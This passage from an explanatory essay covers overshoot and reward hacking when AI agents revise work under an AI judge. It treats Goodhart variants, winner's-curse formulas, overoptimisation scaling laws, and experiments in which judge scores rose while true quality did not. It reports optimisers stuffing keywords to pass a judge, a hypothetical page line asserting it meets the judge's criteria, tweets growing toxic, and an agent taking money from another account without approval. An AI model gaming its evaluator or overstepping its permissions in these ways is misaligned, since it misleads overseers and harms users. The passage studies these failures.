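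The comparison with gradients does hold in one respect. In ordinary training, averaging a gradient over more examples gives a steadier direction. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, saw something similar when they optimised prompts for algebra problems. With five examples per update, accuracy swung so much that the prompt from iteration 56 beat the one from iteration 24 by more than 20 percentage points. Larger batches gave smoother progress but sometimes levelled off at worse prompts. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, found the same trade-off on difficult reasoning tasks, using one, three or five examples per update. But in Ding and colleagues' experiments the loop never settled at any batch size, so taking the last version was risky.

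### Momentum

Momentum is the usual remedy for noisy gradients. It adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so that random errors tend to cancel while consistent directions build up. It can also cause overshoot. On the example curve, k = 0.25 without momentum approaches the peak smoothly. If each step also includes 90% of the previous one, the agent goes like this:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
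|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Q | 0 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 9.96 | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The earlier steps are still carrying x forward when the slope reverses. This causes a late decline that plain gradient ascent could not produce, even though the judge is right in every round.

Methods for language models use "momentum" to mean quite different things. *TextGrad* uses it to mean adding earlier versions of the text to the optimiser's prompt. Peng and colleagues show the optimiser the last three critiques and tell it that, if these keep raising similar issues, its changes have been too small and should be more significant. Their formula multiplies a critique's weight by a factor such as 0.9 for each step back in time. Taken literally, it would give four critiques that agree 3.4 times the weight of one, although in practice the model never calculates this.

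That instruction makes sense while the agent is far from the peak, but it is risky near the peak because a critic with a one-sided rubric can keep generating requests for more branching whatever the agent does. Peng and colleagues found that momentum led to faster convergence on two sets of maths problems, but they tested it together with their cap on the number of changes, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would be safe without the cap.

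The better case for momentum comes from Ding and colleagues, whose version doesn't lengthen the steps. It randomly samples past prompts to build on, favouring those with better scores. Across six benchmarks, the stronger of its two variants raised *TextGrad*'s average accuracy from 73.0% to 74.6%, and results varied less between runs on five of the six. The gain is modest and comes from reusing good prompts, so it isn't evidence for adding up past directions, which is the part of classical momentum that causes overshoot.

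### How language models choose their next setting

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, ran an experiment much closer to the example curve. They gave three models the allowed range of each parameter and a list of past settings with their exact losses, and asked for the next setting. The models received no critique and weren't told what function they were optimising. They were compared with CMA-ES, a classical search method that samples points from a cloud and adapts the cloud's size and shape as results come in. Each run had 50 trials.

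| Problems | Wins, models to CMA-ES | Straightness, models | Straightness, CMA-ES | Area covered, models | Area covered, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 2 parameters | 82 to 18 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, 2 parameters | 40 to 60 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard tests, 2 parameters | 26 to 22 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard tests, 5 parameters | 13 to 35 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 20% | 41% |

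The figures are averages over the three models. Straightness is the distance between the first and last points divided by the path's total length, so a straight line scores 1 and a random walk of this length would score about 0.14. The models kept moving in much the same direction and explored relatively little. This worked well on the random functions, which had many good spots, and badly where the best spot was isolated. With five parameters, the two models that Redko and colleagues tested with larger budgets of 75 or 100 trials still didn't catch up.

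In a separate probe of how the models picked their steps, the researchers evaluated ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked each model for five more. The next proposal was always closer to the best point so far than to the most recent one, and the models then moved towards the minimum in short steps. In their written reasoning, the models described something like following a gradient. Telling them to use Bayesian optimisation, a method that deliberately tries uncertain regions, did not change this pattern.

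The models exploit too greedily, but by staying close to what already works. On average they found their best point between trials 39 and 46 of 50, while CMA-ES found its best between trials 32 and 36. This looks more like steps that are too small than like overshoot.

Small steps are often the sign of a good optimiser. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, followed 15 models through evolutionary searches on eight tasks, including route planning and finding equations to fit data. The strongest optimisers made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed their search. Weaker ones wandered widely, with occasional breakthroughs followed by long stalls. How often a model improved on the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final performance as its ability to solve the task without any search, while the novelty of its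 proposals explained almost none. However, these searches always built on the top fifth of their candidates, so a step that was far too large wasted one attempt but did not harm the rest of the run.

Run B only partly fits this evidence. Its phone-stand agent kept to one direction, as Redko and colleagues' models did, but it kept making drastic changes, while those models took short steps from the best point. The agent was also a much smaller model, had only four revisions, and was prompted to push further. It received written critiques, which the models in the function experiments did not. Repeating the phone-stand task with scores alone would show whether the critiques were part of the problem.

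## Overshoot when the judge is wrong: rewards that continue past the best design

Smaller steps prevent step overshoot, but they don't help when the judge's score peaks past the best design. The agent still moves past that design, a little at a time, and its score improves every round.

### An error that grows with the parameter

Any judge's score equals true quality plus an error, which can be positive or negative:

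J(x) = Q(x) + E(x)

Take the curve from the first section, with x as the boldness of a page's typography, and suppose the judge gives two extra points for every unit of boldness. Then J(x) = Q(x) + 2x:

| x | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(x) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| J(x) | 5.6 | 14.4 | 20 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

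The slope of J is −0.8(x − 5) + 2, which reaches zero at x = 7.5. An agent that maximises J therefore settles at x = 7.5, where quality is 7.5 instead of 10. Between x = 5 and x = 7.5, quality drops by 2.5 points while the error grows by 5, so the score rises by 2.5.

In general, proxy overshoot begins where quality starts to fall while the error rises faster than quality falls:

Q′(x) < 0 and E′(x) > −Q′(x)

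The agent keeps increasing x until quality falls as fast as the judge's error rises. In the example, the error always rises by 2 per unit of x. Quality is flat at x = 5 and falls by 2 per unit at x = 7.5, so the score stops rising there.

Only the slope of the error affects where the agent ends up. A judge that adds three points to every design inflates the scores, but they still peak at x = 5. If the error has slope s, J peaks at 5 + s/0.8, and the agent loses 0.625s² points of quality. Halving the slope from 2 to 1 cuts the loss from 2.5 points to about 0.6. A slope of −2 makes the agent stop too early, at x = 2.5. If the error grows fast enough, J has no peak. An error of 0.4x² cancels the curvature of the quality curve and leaves J = 4x, so the agent keeps going until it hits an outside limit.

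A developer who checks the judge only on early drafts will miss this fault, because J and Q order every pair of designs the same way up to x = 5. Returning to the best-scoring version doesn't help, because that is the version at x = 7.5.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a real case, although the score came from a formula rather than a language model. An agent was tuning a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters. It found that a larger codebook, which allows more and finer clusters, reliably raised the coherence score. But the resulting hierarchy was unusable because its deep levels had split into clusters of one item each. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a third metric for usability. Even then, none of the 15 runs, which totalled more than 150 iterations, met all three usability criteria. The researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted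 and that no amount of tuning would have satisfied them all.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why a score can diverge from quality. These often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens when J is Q plus random noise, because choosing the highest J then favours lucky outputs as well as good ones. If an essay judge's scores for the same text vary by a point or so, the top-scoring draft out of ten is probably good, but not as good as its score indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can estimate how much to discount a high score.

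Extremal Goodhart occurs when J tracks Q for ordinary outputs but not for extreme ones. The judge may have learned a simplified rule that fits only the ordinary range, or quality may depend on different things outside it. For example, an essay judge may reward length because 800-word drafts are usually better than 300-word ones, and the agent may then write 5,000 words. The J = Q + 2x example is also a case of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

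In causal Goodhart, changing the thing the judge measures breaks its connection with quality. Well-researched essays tend to have many references, because careful research produces both references and good arguments. A judge that rewards references may therefore rank ordinary essays fairly accurately. But if an agent only adds references, it raises the score without improving the research.

Adversarial Goodhart needs another actor whose goals differ from the user's. For example, an agent might add a line to a web page stating that the page meets all the judge's criteria. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A revision loop creates a similar incentive because the agent is instructed to raise J. The agent doesn't need to intend to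 deceive. The optimiser that found it could raise its score by repeating keywords was exploiting something the judge's designers had not considered.

Only some of these mechanisms can make quality fall. If noise is independent of quality and follows a bell curve, the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average reflects real quality, on average. Quality falls only when there is also something else, such as an extreme design, a broken causal link, or noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

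### The winner's curse

In auction theory, the disappointment from noise is called the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose the judge scores several equally good versions, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of three scores will exceed the true quality by 0.85 points on average. With ten versions the excess is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Trying more versions therefore raises the best score on average, even if the versions are no better.

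*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the measured gain of the best candidate overstates its real gain:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and κ is the expected maximum for that number of draws (1.54 for ten). If h² is 0.5 and σ is 1, the best of ten candidates looks 0.77 points better than it is. Any error that all the candidates share adds to this overestimate, but the shared error averages zero when the system scores them on fresh data.

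Accepting a revision only if it scores higher than the current version can make the bias worse. The same paper considers a change that makes the design worse by e, scored with noise whose standard deviation is also e. The score will go up about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the change appears to improve the design by about 0.53e. If most of an agent's proposals are harmful, as they may be near a peak, a loop that accepts only apparent improvements can therefore make the design worse while its recorded score goes up.

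How much of the gain is real depends on whether the judge can distinguish between outputs for the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing its highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge's scores also tied in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61% in a test with two answers per prompt.

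### When noise can make quality fall

Noise can cause a real decline if it is larger for bad outputs than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studied best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that correct answers score higher on average, but that scores for wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher average wins. With many, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer that the judge badly overrated. For normally distributed scores, the turnover comes at roughly

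n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers average one point more and have a standard deviation of 1, a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers puts the turnover at about 7 samples. A standard deviation of 1.25 puts it at about 3,000. The formula shows where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one, which is only approximately where accuracy peaks. Even so, the example shows that a small difference in noise can decide whether anyone ever encounters the decline.

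Rare, enormous errors can have a similar effect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how expected quality changes when a system keeps only outputs that score above a rising threshold, assuming that the error is independent of quality. If the error is light-tailed enough, as with a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are much more common, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to the average for unselected outputs, because almost every extremely high score then comes from an extreme error unrelated to quality.

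If the judge's error is independent of quality, better outputs are always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so selection can't push expected quality below its starting level, though quality can rise and then fall back towards that level. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use "weak" for the form of the law in which over-optimising is useless and "strong" for the form in which it is harmful.

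*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. In one of its examples, large errors are most likely when quality is low, and raising the threshold drives expected quality towards its minimum. But when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold, even if the two are correlated.

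For revision loops, a dependent error is probably the bigger concern. Kwa and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by one language model were approximately normal. They also point out that a bounded score rules out their catastrophic case, and most language-model judges score on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. But even on a fixed scale, an error can grow with boldness, length or the number of references.

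### The 2022 curves

The best-known measurements of this kind of decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they had one large reward model stand in for the user. Its score, the "gold" reward, corresponded to Q. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and the scores from these models corresponded to J. They then optimised J, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

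They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is zero if the optimised system produces the same outputs with the same probabilities as the original model, and it grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

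Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

In both formulas, a controls the early gains and b controls how soon they turn into losses. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for illustration. The peak is at d = 2, so the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples:

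| Samples n | 1 | 10 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in gold reward | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Ten samples achieve most of the possible gain. Going well past the peak loses little of that gain at first, and it would not disappear until about 24 million samples. With the same a and b, the curve for reinforcement learning would peak at d of about 20, but Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each method, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer. They found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against J instead.

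Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood optimisation better. When a larger model wrote the answers, they were better from the start, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as with a smaller model.

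Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple regressional noise would have let the gold reward keep rising. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, because their GPT-3 models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. That reasoning doesn't apply to the much stronger models of 2026. Their experiments also measured the disagreement between two reward models, and any disagreement between the gold model and people would add to it.

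### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

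While K is below roughly log M, more optimisation helps, and the gain grows with the square root of K, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. Beyond that point, the judge doesn't contain enough information about the user's preferences to justify optimising further.

Their proof gives an upper limit on the gain of σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the second term is 7.6, so optimising beyond a KL divergence of 7.6, or about 5,400 samples with best-of-n, doesn't raise the limit. For a larger K to raise it much, the judge needs far more data, because the logarithm grows slowly. By the short formula, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

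Aouad and colleagues tested that range. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward and trained much smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. For each amount of data, M, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, the proposed law, a curve in √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and its fit was clearly distinguishable from the law's only for the larger models. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

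So the peak of the 2022 curve moves outwards as the judge gets more evidence, rather than being fixed for each optimisation method. The new formula explains why the gains stop, but not why quality falls afterwards. The theoretical judge that achieves the predicted growth gives the best possible estimate of quality from the comparisons. Within the model, the expected score of whatever the optimiser selects then equals its expected quality, so further optimisation may be useless but does no harm. Real judges give worse estimates, so quality can still decline.

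Most judges in revision loops are general-purpose models working from written instructions, so there is no M to put into the formula. The nearest equivalent may be their evidence about a particular user's taste, such as the graded examples that Rajasekaran gave the web-page evaluator.

### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the shapes the quality curve can take when a system selects from a fixed model's outputs. They define the hacking threshold as the amount of optimisation beyond which expected true reward falls even though J and the KL divergence keep rising.

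They replace each output's score with its rank, u, from 0 for the model's lowest-scoring output to 1 for its highest. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank, but best-of-n makes higher ranks more likely, giving u the density n·u^(n−1).

Suppose that quality depends on rank as Q(u) = u − u¹⁰. It rises until about the 77th percentile and then falls to zero at the very top. Because the average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), expected quality is

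n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) = 9n/((n + 1)(n + 10))

This is 0.41 for a single sample, 0.52 for the best of three, 0.41 for the best of ten and 0.08 for the best of a hundred. The hacking threshold is at three samples, and at ten, selecting with the judge is no better than taking a single sample.

The theorem says that, as selection gets stronger, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It requires stronger selection to shift probability consistently towards higher ranks, as best-of-n does. This leaves four regimes, which depend on how quality changes with rank at the two ends of the judge's ranking:

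| Regime | Quality near the bottom | Quality near the top | Expected quality under stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Falls |

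Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 if the judge ranks it between the 60th and 80th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Expected quality is 0.32 for the best of 3, 0.16 for the best of 15, 0.70 for the best of 250 and 0.37 for the best of 1,000, so it changes direction three times as n grows. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if quality has a single peak across the judge's ranking, as in the earlier example. A developer who sees quality dip therefore can't be sure whether it will recover without knowing something about how quality varies across that ranking.

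Soft best-of-n chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λJ), where J is the judge's score, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Take three candidates with judge scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and true qualities of 4, 10 and 7. Expected quality is 7 both for a random choice and for always taking the top-scoring candidate. At λ = 2 the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%, and expected quality is 7.46, almost exactly the maximum for any λ.

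Raising λ increases the expected true reward while higher-ranked candidates are still better on average, meaning that true reward and proxy rank covary positively when candidates are weighted by their current chances of selection. The threshold is the λ at which this covariance reaches zero, and raising λ further lowers the expected true reward. Finding this threshold requires some measurements of true quality, which Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses to calculate it.

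Although the paper calls its theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", only one of the four regimes has the typical rise and fall. A decline may also affect only outputs too rare to matter. If quality collapses only for the highest-scoring one in a million outputs, the best of a hundred will be one of them about once in ten thousand tries. *Whether or Where?* (2026) measures true quality against score rank in a fixed pool of candidates to test separately whether quality falls among the highest-scoring outputs and whether the fall occurs within a practical number of samples.

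Experiments in reinforcement learning also suggest that declines are common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small simulated environments, such as grids, using proxy rewards that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They give a geometric explanation, in which true reward usually rises as long as the agent is free to move in the direction the proxy favours. When the agent reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and move along that limit, and the new direction may lower true reward. An essay with a fixed word count could work the same way. At first the agent can make room for examples by cutting unnecessary words, but once those are gone, every new example replaces part of the argument.

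### From sampling to a loop

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem covers one-shot sampling, where every candidate comes from the same model and the judge's scores affect only which one the system keeps. It could apply within a single round of a revision loop if the agent wrote several independent drafts and kept the best. It doesn't apply across rounds, because each proposal depends on the last score. This changes the pool of likely outputs every time, so there is no fixed ranking in which quality could have a single peak. A loop may recover after a decline by switching to a different approach, as the web-page generator did when it built the 3D gallery.

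The difference can make a loop more vulnerable to a bad judge. If J = Q + 2x, as before, and an agent's first drafts have an average boldness of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the draft with the highest J out of 100 will typically have a boldness of about 5.5, where true quality is 9.9. Best-of-n is fairly safe here simply because only about one draft in 300,000 reaches a boldness of 7.5, where J peaks. But a loop that starts at 3 and raises boldness by 1.5 each round gets there in three revisions.

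Gao and colleagues saw a related difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A revision loop also builds on its previous result, so the number of versions it has tried is a poor guide to how far it has moved. Run B of the phone stand, for example, moved far from its starting settings in only four revisions.

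## Experiments in which judge scores rose and true quality did not

To detect proxy overshoot, researchers need a measure of true quality that the agent never sees. In 2024, Pan and colleagues paid people to grade every version of the essays their loop produced. Later experiments mostly used answer keys, unit tests or automatic checks. As the judge's score rose, true quality often stayed flat and sometimes fell.

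### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays from students' college applications. A judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. An author model then rewrote the essay. This was repeated until there were five rewrites, or six versions counting the original. In each run, either GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4 played both roles. The judge and the author each saw either one or three earlier rounds, and testing all four combinations on every essay took 92 runs per model.

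The researchers hired 23 human graders who were native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. Nobody graded two versions from the same run, so the graders could not reward an essay for improving on its previous version. The researchers also used an "offline" judge with the same model and rubric, but it received one essay at a time and its scores did not influence the loop.

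With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the raters did. The judge's scores levelled off at the end, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

Conventions was the only rubric item on which both the judge's and the human scores kept rising. On the others, human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. This may be because an essay has a limited number of grammatical errors and correcting them rarely does harm, whereas a writer can easily add too much description.

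GPT-4 also gave higher scores than people did, especially to the middle versions. But people's scores for its later essays rose, so the loop inflated the judge's scores without causing the late decline.

The judge may not have caused all of the fall in human scores with GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues did not run the loop without feedback, so repeated rewriting could have caused some of the damage, as it did in Kim's table-reading loop. But rewriting would not explain why the judge in the loop scored the same essays much higher than the offline judge did.

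### How the conversation affected the score

With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge and the people depended on how much of the conversation each role saw:

| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

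Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same history matters more than having a long one. They suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in similar ways. They also suggest that both roles are prone to the same shortcuts because they use the same model, so the author writes essays that both overrate.

The offline judge's scores are evidence against the second suggestion. That judge was also GPT-3.5, so if the rewritten essays had exploited a weakness in how GPT-3.5 scores essays, it should have overrated them too. Much of the error therefore seems to have come from the conversation rather than the essays. Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a judge from a different model, so they did not test the effect of sharing a model.

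A sample run they published, in which GPT-3.5 saw three earlier rounds, may show how a conversation can mislead a judge. The judge first asked for more vivid description, then praised the description in the next version. The author strengthened it again, changing "heavy rain" to "torrential rain", and added a closing reflection on leadership. The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, the judge repeated its paragraph of praise word for word, then asked for more detail and reflection.

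A judge without the history would have had no earlier praise to copy. But the judge also lowered its scores for depth (from 9 to 8) and details (from 9 to 7) in that round, so it did not simply copy its earlier verdict. Copying also doesn't explain why the gap was smaller when the judge saw three earlier rounds and the author saw one. With only 23 essays per setting, a gap can be real without being statistically significant, so the evidence that matching histories matter is weaker than it appears from the table.

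### A judge that doesn't know the task

The offline judge lacked the history but still had the rubric. In a revision loop from October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a judge that lacked the task itself. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. A model revised 1,080 answers, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. It had the original instruction every time, but the feedback varied:

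| What the model received | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from a judge that saw only the answer | 90 | 331 | −0.145 |
| A request to revise, with no comments | 98 | 56 | +0.025 |

Comments from a judge that had seen the instruction raised the pass rate by 0.038, and an exact list of the failed constraints raised it by 0.059. With comments from a judge that had not seen the instruction, the model fixed about as many constraints as it did without comments, but broke six times as many. Of the 331 constraints it broke, 185 were ones the judge had criticised even though the answer already met them, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other edits.

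The damage also grew with each round. On a subset of 300 answers, the pass rate with the uninformed judge fell from 0.851 to 0.731, 0.706 and 0.683 over three rounds. With only a request to revise and no comments from the judge, it ended at 0.899, so rewriting alone can't explain the decline. The essay experiment lacked this comparison.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints, and it did nearly as much damage as a judge that saw none of the task. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but a company hides the constraints if it puts its requirements in a system prompt and shows the judge only the user's message.

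These pass rates measure Q, not the judge's score. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's feedback can lower Q, but not that the judge's score rose as Q fell.

### Harm that the score leaves out

Sometimes a loop improves what the judge measures but does harm elsewhere. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), the other early study of in-context reward hacking, examines this problem; its lead author is not the Pan of the essay experiment. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The study measured this with simulated people.

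The tweet and essay experiments therefore show different failures. In the essay experiment, the judge and the people were supposed to measure the same thing with the same rubric, but the judge stopped measuring it accurately. In the tweet experiment, the engagement score could have been perfectly accurate, because it did not include toxicity.

Whether the tweets got worse overall depends on what the user wanted. A user who cared only about engagement got what they asked for, though it may have harmed other people. For a user who also wanted to avoid toxic tweets, Q includes toxicity and J does not, so Q may fall while J rises. Adding toxicity to the score could help this user, but measuring engagement more accurately would not. In the essay loop, the rubric already included depth and style, so adding criteria would not have addressed the problem.

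The tweet study also distinguishes between refining an output, where a model uses feedback to improve one thing, such as a tweet, and refining a policy, where it changes how it goes about a task. An example of policy refinement is an agent whose payment fails because an account is empty. It might solve the problem by taking money from another account without the user's approval.

Most of the loops discussed so far refine outputs, so an error usually affects one essay or one design. A loop can also rewrite an agent's instructions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, but people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

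### Learning the judge's favourite words

In the keyword case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent checked contract clauses for violations and explained each one. A judge then decided whether the agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. Another model, the optimiser, repeatedly revised the agent's prompt to raise the pass rate.

The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, so the optimiser could raise the score by telling the agent to surround every explanation with standard wording that contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding violations did not improve.

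Part of the rise may have been deserved. The same paper describes the judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If this happened often, the original 23.1% was too low, and the new wording may have helped some good explanations pass. Precision in finding violations doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, so it can't show whether any of the rise was deserved.

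The size of the jump is also uncertain because the tests were small, with at most 19 compliance cases in a set. If both percentages come from a single set, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two figures would be based on different numbers of cases.

### Wrong answers that convince several judges

A new judge without the history exposed the inflated scores in the essay experiment, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case where a new judge was not enough. A Qwen3-4B model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the kind of answers it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

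The wrong answers had become more convincing, and not only to the model that wrote them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Judges from all three families together | 44% | 55% |

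To test whether the judge's approval was responsible, Zhou ran a control that used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose slightly, and the judge did not accept wrong answers more often.

The experiment made the problem unusually severe. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The possible gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong:

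pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap therefore can't be larger than 1 − accuracy. At an accuracy of about 0.2, it can reach 0.8, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason normally and started with an accuracy of 0.84, the gap after training was only 0.09. So a judge's approval is most likely to be misleading on tasks the agent usually gets wrong.

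That experiment changed the model's weights through training, so it was not a revision loop. Zhou saw a similar pattern without training when a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. When the judge picked the best of 16 programs instead of being given only one, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests hardly changed, from 27% to 29%. This is closer to a revision loop, although the model wrote its programs without seeing the judge's verdicts, so it could not learn from them.

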